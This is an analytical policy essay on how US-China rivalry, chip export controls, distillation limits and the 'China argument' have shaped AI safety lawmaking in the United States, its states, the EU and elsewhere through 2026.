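The IFP calculation that Scott Alexander cites puts the American compute advantage at about two to one if the United States sold China large numbers of chips, compared with nine to one under export controls. That change would mean a little over two doublings of China's relative compute. If each doubling shortens the American lead by 3.25 months, as IFP's other figures imply, the controls account for about seven months, roughly the whole lead. This estimate is rough because it assumes that individual companies' compute would change in the same proportion as national totals. But it explains why people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy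 treat chip sales as a larger decision than testing rules, which would shorten the lead by days or weeks.

The controls seem to have cost the United States little so far. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. According to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that total revenue would not suffer because other customers were waiting for the chips. Satellite makers, by contrast, did not have other customers waiting to buy.

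### Whether controls build up China's own chip industry

Huang has long argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers, and Trump made the same point in November. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and in 2024 Beijing set up a third national chip fund of about $47 billion, roughly as large as the first two combined. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University says China largely refused the H200s because it preferred to develop its own industry.

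Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. That is true, but the controls may still have added to them. Huawei's output is falling relative to Nvidia's, but that isn't conclusive either, because Huawei could be growing quickly while Nvidia grows faster. A better argument is that money can't easily replace the tools China lacks. China still has no extreme ultraviolet machines and can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Part of Huawei's apparent progress also came from abroad, since intermediaries had obtained at least two million of the main components for its chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

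Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 also weakens Huang's case. If imported chips would discourage Chinese chipmaking, Beijing had a strong reason to resist them, and it did. Chinese officials probably learned from the controls that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, and a later offer to sell didn't remove that concern. Controls on chips may therefore have permanently strengthened China's motivation to make its own, while controls on chipmaking tools still limit its ability to do so.

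### Rare earths and other minerals

China has answered with export controls of its own. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for products including cars and missiles. It extended those controls that October.

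China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, and its retaliatory mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times. In South Korea at the end of October, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended several controls for a year, and Washington suspended a new rule that would have extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

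China has extended its suspension of the minerals ban, but only to 27 January 2027, shortly after the tariff truce ends on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has kept its licensing system and still bans sales to the American military. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the rule on rented chips but had not reimposed the minerals ban. It also has a reason to keep its rare-earth controls suspended, because reimposing them would destroy the truce, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

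When China cuts off supplies, it pushes other countries to find substitutes, just as the United States does. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on China from about 90 to about 60 per cent. That took roughly a decade, and China can do a great deal of damage in the meantime. Anyone who plans to slow American AI development while relying on chip controls to hold China back has to allow for the chance that Washington will trade the controls away for minerals halfway through.

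### Limits on distillation

Chip controls also lose some of their value if Chinese developers can copy American models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic wants Congress to declare distillation without permission illegal and to make it easier for American companies to share evidence about it. The White House has issued a memo on the problem, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic adds that chip controls hinder distillation, because it still takes compute.

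The companies' own restrictions go further than the law. In September 2025 Anthropic cut off majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chhabra said this put national security ahead of near-term profit, and that as far as Anthropic knew, no other frontier developer had done it. Being the only one also weakens Anthropic's restriction, since a distiller needs only one willing supplier.

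A grey market lets some buyers get around even a common policy. ChinaTalk describes "transfer stations", businesses that resell access to Anthropic's Claude through foreign proxies. Some also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. In September Anthropic reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, more than nine times the total it had reported in February for all the Chinese companies it named then. Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

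Controlling distillation is more like controlling encryption than controlling the machine tools used to make Soviet submarine propellers, because the export is text, which a company must also show to its paying customers. Limits on distillation can probably make copying slower and more expensive, but a plan that needs them to work almost perfectly is unlikely to succeed.

### Time for caution

Amodei argues for controls on the grounds that a larger lead lets democracies develop AI more carefully. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments afraid to regulate. It thinks tighter controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, so a lead of that length would let the United States take the time even if China never slowed down, though doing so would use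 up the lead.

Controls create such an opportunity, but nobody has to use it. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing and nobody has slowed down. Chhabra argued for as large a lead as possible and didn't propose giving up any of it. His main safety proposal was voluntary standards for testing and disclosure, which he said would naturally lead allied countries to prefer American models.

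Anthropic gains from tighter controls, which leave more chips for American buyers and fewer for its Chinese competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest, as long as it has chips to spare. Neither company's interest settles the question, but Anthropic's argument would be more convincing if it included a rule for how much of a wider lead American developers would devote to safety.

Anthropic also claims that talks with China go best when the American advantage is large. The history of arms control is mixed evidence for this. The United States negotiated the test ban while it was ahead. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had atomic bombs, and agreed to limit missiles after it had nearly caught up.

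### Containment

Critics say chip controls convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. Washington has done little to prevent that reading. When BIS announced the November rule, it said the purpose was to protect national security and American technology, and didn't mention accidents or loss of control. Chen Hong of East China Normal University called the rule "technological containment" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Chinese officials protested about coercion and trade, and didn't connect the rule to safety talks.

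Beijing's actions support the critics less than its statements do. Despite the new rule, Xi promised Trump more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen, and China's summary of the meeting didn't mention chips, as CNA notes. But the talks have involved few demands on China so far, and the critics' claim is still untested on inspections and limits on training, where suspicion should matter more.

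The effect of export controls probably depends on how Washington presents them. If it describes them as ordinary competition, Beijing can oppose them in trade talks and discuss AI accidents separately. But calling them a safety measure gives Beijing reason to ask, about every safety proposal, whether more controls will follow.

### Trading chips for safety commitments

Some people would settle the conflict with a bargain. China wants chips or an end to the controls, and the United States wants a safer Chinese AI industry, so each could offer the other something it wants.

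Based on IFP's figures, a deal that doubled China's compute would take about 3.25 months off the American lead. Suppose that in return China agreed that its developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and that this slowed them by two months, as Lifland estimates for the United States. The American lead would still shrink by about five weeks. Washington might think that a fair trade if it was confident China would observe the wait, but this is one of the hardest promises to check.

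Sheehan thinks safety work done as a concession won't succeed, and says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials come to the dialogue only to get export controls loosened. His approach relies on each government protecting itself for its own reasons, and rewards could weaken those reasons. If Beijing expected chips in return for testing its models, it might delay tests it would otherwise have required.

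Trading chips for safety commitments also creates a timing problem for Washington, because the chips keep working after delivery while the commitments depend on China's continued compliance. Washington can't take the chips back after a violation, and in the meantime they make the Chinese models it worries about more capable.

Washington has also given away much of what it could have offered. It allowed H200 sales in return for a 25 per cent tariff and asked for no safety measures. China then restricted the chips at its own border, so offering more of them would hardly persuade it to accept inspectors. Beijing would presumably concede more for Blackwell chips or advanced chipmaking tools, but selling these would do the most damage to the American lead. Tools are the worst thing to trade, because a factory can keep making chips long after an agreement has collapsed.

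Rented computing power would suit a bargain better than exported chips, which can't be returned. The Commerce Department could license a data centre in Malaysia to serve a Chinese developer on condition that the developer tested every large model it trained there. The operator could partly observe whether the developer complied, and could cut off access after a violation. This arrangement doesn't answer Sheehan's objection about motives, and a company could do the minimum in Malaysia and ignore the tests at home. Beijing might also refuse because its developers would depend on permission that Washington could withdraw, and it has been trying to escape that dependence since 2022.

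## What the China argument does to lawmaking in the United States and elsewhere

Chinese officials don't help write American AI rules, but Americans who oppose a rule often invoke China. That doesn't prove the China argument changed any rules, because most of these rules also had opponents with other reasons. The best evidence comes from cases where the rule's text is available from before and after someone made the argument.

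### The order on testing new models

In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of the largest AI companies to watch President Trump sign an executive order. The order was a response to Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find weaknesses in the software of banks, hospitals and governments. It would have set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give federal agencies access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release, so that the agencies could test them and prepare defences.

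On 21 May, Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for an executive order on AI hours before it was due to start. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which relays the Washington Post's account, describes several objections from Sacks. He said companies would treat the voluntary review as compulsory, that it could delay even small updates, and that a later president might abuse it. He also warned that long reviews would give China an advantage. The Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called too, but Musk and Meta both say the two men spoke to Trump only after he had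 made his decision, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*

Some officials argued for the order by saying that, without a review, China could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure. A fair assessment of the order's effect on the rivalry must therefore compare the delay for American companies with the extra time hospitals and banks get to repair their software.

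Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows the government up to 30 days of access before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners". Press reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the public may have to wait longer. The order also says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, as the May draft had. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the only other notable change was a formal role for the commerce secretary.

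The cancellation delayed the order by 12 days, and the revision cut the longest review by 60 days. The China argument probably contributed to the cancellation, since both Sacks and Trump used it, but it is less clearly responsible for the shorter review. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that other companies had already asked for 14 days, although OpenAI's lobbyist broadly supported the draft. Sacks had also asked for a shorter period earlier that week, when he still said he could accept the order. These requests make the 30-day review look like an ordinary compromise.

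Sean Cooksey of BGR, a lobbying firm, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, because "practically the same document was signed anyway". Neither version could have reduced the United States' lead by much, because participation was voluntary and a company that took part could keep working on its next model during the review.

### Lobbying

Technology companies were using the argument long before anyone proposed rules for frontier models. The magazine Transformer traces it to 2018, when Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a privacy scandal at Facebook. He warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. In its submission on Trump's 2025 AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. Transformer isn't neutral, because its main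 funder also pays for work on catastrophic AI risks and has close links to Anthropic, but the adverts and submissions it cites are public.

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, paid for a website that said California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The 2024 bill would have required companies to test their most expensive models, be able to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated reason was that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. The website may have helped create pressure for a veto, but Newsom's stated reasons don't show that fear of China decided it.

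The argument also came too late to explain the repeal of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to share safety test results with the government. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have been the reason. Sacks nevertheless invoked the acceptability requirement, saying R1 had proved Trump right because Biden had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

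In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Its backers stood to profit from lighter regulation whether or not China was catching up.

### The attempt to override state laws

The China argument has been less successful against state laws. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Representative David Joyce said at a hearing that the growing patchwork of state laws could "jeopardize our global leadership", according to TechTarget's *State AI law moratorium shapes congressional debate*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December House Republicans failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, even though Trump supported it.

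Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, claimed that about 1,200 state proposals and laws would hand leadership in AI to China. Semafor's *Debatable* quotes the group's director alongside Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, who wanted a national minimum standard that states could exceed. Other conservatives pointed out that Texas, Florida and Utah had done more than Congress to hold AI companies to account.

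Conflicting state laws can waste a company's time, but that has little to do with how strict they are, since even 50 weak laws could contradict one another. One demanding federal law would end the inconsistency. If the worry is China, what matters is the total delay, whichever government causes it.

After failing in Congress, the administration turned to the courts. An executive order can direct the Justice Department to challenge a state law, though it can't repeal one. The department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

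A proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. In exchange, the federal FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to publish their plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A Republican has thus introduced a binding federal safety bill that, by these accounts, requires nothing of China.

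### Permission to slow down voluntarily

Amodei's call for slower AI progress in September 2026 prompted the most direct statements of the China argument. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, so Johnson's objection applied better to the bill from Sanders and Casar.

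Johnson also said AI companies were free to slow down. "They don't need the government to tell them," he said a few days later, in NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Sacks agreed and said he supported any company that chose to be careful with a frightening model. But if slower American progress would let China overtake the United States, it shouldn't matter whether companies slowed down by choice or by law.

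The two men could reply that a company can end a voluntary slowdown the day China catches up, while Congress might take years to repeal a law. That is a reasonable argument for giving a law an expiry date or a way to suspend it. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Sacks also accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using rules to protect established companies from newer ones. That is a serious concern about some rules, but it would apply equally if China had no AI industry.

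Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". According to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, the remark seemed aimed partly at Americans who opposed data centres near their homes. Their complaints are mostly about electricity, water and land, so the China argument has spread well beyond safety rules. By early October Bessent was still criticising "alarmism", but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

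Trump said on 26 September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". He also rejected joint work on AI, saying that a leader shouldn't open up to its rival (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). But in January 2025, Sacks had defended the repeal of Biden's order by saying that R1 showed how close the race was. If a narrow lead and a wide one both count against regulation, the argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead. Qian found the same problem when nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough.

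Three days later Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Zuckerberg, whose company was among those the accord was meant to restrain, had suggested it at the state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it, according to reports relayed by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

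### The new Congress

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes many proposals, none of which it presents as conditional on China. They would slow American developers by very different amounts:

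- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, which need not delay research at all.
- Senator Maria Cantwell wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports.
- Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until the government has put safeguards in place.

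Only Khanna's proposal would clearly risk a large part of the lead. Opponents can still cite China against all three proposals, and they don't need to persuade many people. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need 67 senators and, with every member voting, 290 representatives, which is 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than Democrats have.

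Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry, which he sees as vital to global competition and the stock market, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, bipartisan measures such as children's online safety and chip export controls are expected to have the best chance of passing. The new majority also makes Congress less likely to override state laws. Rivalry with China may therefore make it easier to pass rules that hold China back and harder to pass rules that slow American developers.

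### Anthropic's conditional pause

Companies apply similar reasoning to one another. Anthropic's original safety policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company revised that commitment so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

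If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI continued, Anthropic would lose influence and money, and the most advanced model would soon come from a company Anthropic might consider less careful. But at most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every company adopted the same policy, all but the leader would be exempt from pausing. If the leader were only slightly ahead, no company would have to pause.

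Anthropic's condition is about being overtaken, so the company could pause without a competitor's consent if it were far enough ahead. But the company decides how large a lead is "significant", and it would lose sales if it decided that its lead was large enough to stop.

The change also suggests that voluntary restraint is less reliable than Johnson and Sacks assume. A company that expects its competitors to continue has good reason to avoid a long pause, unless a law binds those competitors too. The new policy still allowed some restraint, and Anthropic postponed a training run later in 2026.

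### Governments that did not wait

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier AI without asking China to do the same. These are the main duties in three of them:

| Law | Main duties | Largest fines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
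| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general models | Test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines a year later |

Most duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model needs extra precautions if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation.

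Industry opposition weakened the state laws. California's SB 53, which became law after the veto of SB 1047, left out the earlier bill's compulsory audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The New York legislature originally set fines of up to $10 million and $30 million and prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's. Competition was one objection to these bills, but companies also disliked the cost, the liability and the prospect of different rules in each state.

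In Europe, the feared competitor was the United States at least as often as China. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of general models to regulate themselves, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral. The EU nevertheless kept binding duties. In July 2026, it postponed its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It did so partly out of concern for competitiveness and partly because technical standards were unfinished. The postponement did not cover the main duties for frontier models.

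Nobody has measured a loss of position caused by any of these laws. SB 53 had been in force for 11 months when ChinaTalk estimated the American lead at six to seven months, close to Epoch's average of seven months since 2023. That makes a large loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a loss of a week or two, which the estimates are too rough to detect and other changes could have hidden.

Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American business, blames excessive regulation for leaving Europe "woefully behind" in important digital industries. The frontier duties can't have caused that, since European developers were well behind before the duties began. A shortage of investment and compute contributed, and older privacy rules may have too. European users have sometimes received products late or not at all. In 2024 Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable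 regulation.

Like China's own rules, these laws suggest that a government can require reports and some testing without visibly weakening its competitive position, but they provide no evidence about the effects of a long pause or a cap on compute.

### Races to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, each government weakens its rules because it fears that companies or power will move to a more permissive country. This can happen even if the other country isn't more permissive. Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's order by citing China's supposed lack of safety rules, although Chinese companies already faced heavier testing requirements than American ones.

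AI regulation provides some evidence of the pattern. Chinese regulators softened their 2023 draft after ChatGPT appeared. In early 2025 Britain postponed a planned AI bill, and the Guardian reported that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adapt.

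Leaders on each side can also justify faster AI development by pointing to the other's ambitions. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China was pushing for AI leadership because it would never let any country dominate AI (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). Bessent could use nearly the same argument to justify American efforts to lead China.

But lawmakers have often resisted the pressure to race to the bottom, and they have mostly weakened or delayed rules rather than dropping them. California passed a second bill after the first failed, and the EU kept its duties for frontier AI. American lawmakers also face opposing pressure from the public, since 66 per cent of registered voters in an October poll wanted more AI regulation.

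### The spread of strict rules

Strict rules can also spread through market access. A government requires every company selling in its territory to meet its standard, wherever the company is based. If the market is valuable enough, companies comply, and if making two versions of the product is expensive, they sell the stricter version everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" after the state's car emissions rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect" for EU law.

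Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a year in Europe and pays $100 million a year to comply with European rules. It will stay in that market, but it would leave a small country that imposed the same costs if it earned only $50 million a year there. Moving its headquarters from California to Texas wouldn't exempt it from a rule that applied to everyone who sold in California.

Frontier safety rules should spread more easily than many other AI rules. A company trains a large model once, so if it tests that model for dangerous abilities to satisfy EU rules, customers in Brazil benefit too. A rule about how schools or employers use AI is easier to confine to one region. Weak protections can also spread. When the United States limited the strength of exported encryption, American companies sometimes sold the weak export version to everyone.

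Governments also copy one another's laws. Heather told Congress that bills in Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia echoed the EU's. But Virginia's governor vetoed the state's bill, and Colorado's rules on automated decisions now start in January 2027 instead of February 2026. California's frontier law has had more lasting influence. New York moved towards it, and the FRONTIER Act has similar duties and adds audits, which California's law lacks. Adam Kovacevich, whose group Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, complains that state laws are becoming a "de facto national standard".

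Governments can bind Chinese companies without Beijing's consent by setting conditions on market access, at least when those companies want foreign customers. The EU's duties for frontier models apply to a sufficiently powerful model from DeepSeek as they do to one from OpenAI. European authorities have also shown that they will act against a Chinese service, as when Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. Regulators have much less power over open-weight models, and no European rule can stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model that it never sells in Europe.

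### Countries outside the contest

Most countries have neither a leading AI developer nor a market as valuable as Europe's. Kenya, for example, has no say in how much risk the United States and China take, even though an American or Chinese AI agent could attack a Kenyan hospital. The requirement that safety rules be acceptable to China does not extend to Kenya or the other countries that would share the harm.

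Under the American executive order, developers and the US government together choose the trusted partners that get early access to powerful models, with the stated aim of protecting critical infrastructure. A foreign bank that isn't chosen could be attacked with a new model before its own engineers have had time to use it. Even paying customers can lose access suddenly, as happened when a US order in mid-2026 cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models.

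These countries do have some influence. They can refuse to buy models that haven't passed a respected foreign test, which takes less expertise than creating their own. If several adopted the same standard, a company that refused it would lose a region instead of one small market. Some also host data centres that the two powers want. But a country that imposes conditions alone may receive new models later, and many governments would think the delay outweighed the gain in safety.

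### A veto for the rival

If the United States will not adopt a rule until China accepts it, China can block the rule by doing nothing, without giving a reason. That would be true even of rules that mainly protect Americans, such as a duty to report an escaped agent to the US government. Beijing might prefer to refuse if it thought American accidents would hurt the United States more than China. Washington would not gain the same power over Chinese law by refusing its consent, because Beijing has regulated AI since 2022 without asking for it.

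In practice, Americans would exercise much of this veto. Beijing seldom says clearly whether it would accept a particular rule, so opponents in Washington can claim that it would not. Sacks and Johnson made their case without needing a statement from a Chinese official.

The best argument for taking China into account is that a rule that ignores it may not last. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. If a Chinese model took the lead soon after Congress passed a safety law, many people would blame the law, whether or not it was the cause. The next Congress might then repeal the whole law, including the parts that had done no harm.

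A mild rule that lasts can reduce risk more than a strict one that is soon repealed. Suppose a strict rule would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point each year but Congress would repeal it after two years, while a milder rule would reduce it by 0.4 points each year and last for ten. The milder rule would reduce the risk by about four points in total, compared with two for the strict rule. The strict rule could still be better if most of the danger fell in the next two years, as people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly believe.

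This is a good reason to consider how China will respond and to allow burdensome rules to be revised if the lead shrinks, but it doesn't make China's consent necessary. A law could require regular public estimates of the delay it causes, which would make it harder to blame the law for setbacks it didn't cause. Such estimates should make reporting duties and short tests fairly easy to defend. A long pause would be much harder to sustain, because if China advanced during it, opponents could point to a real loss.
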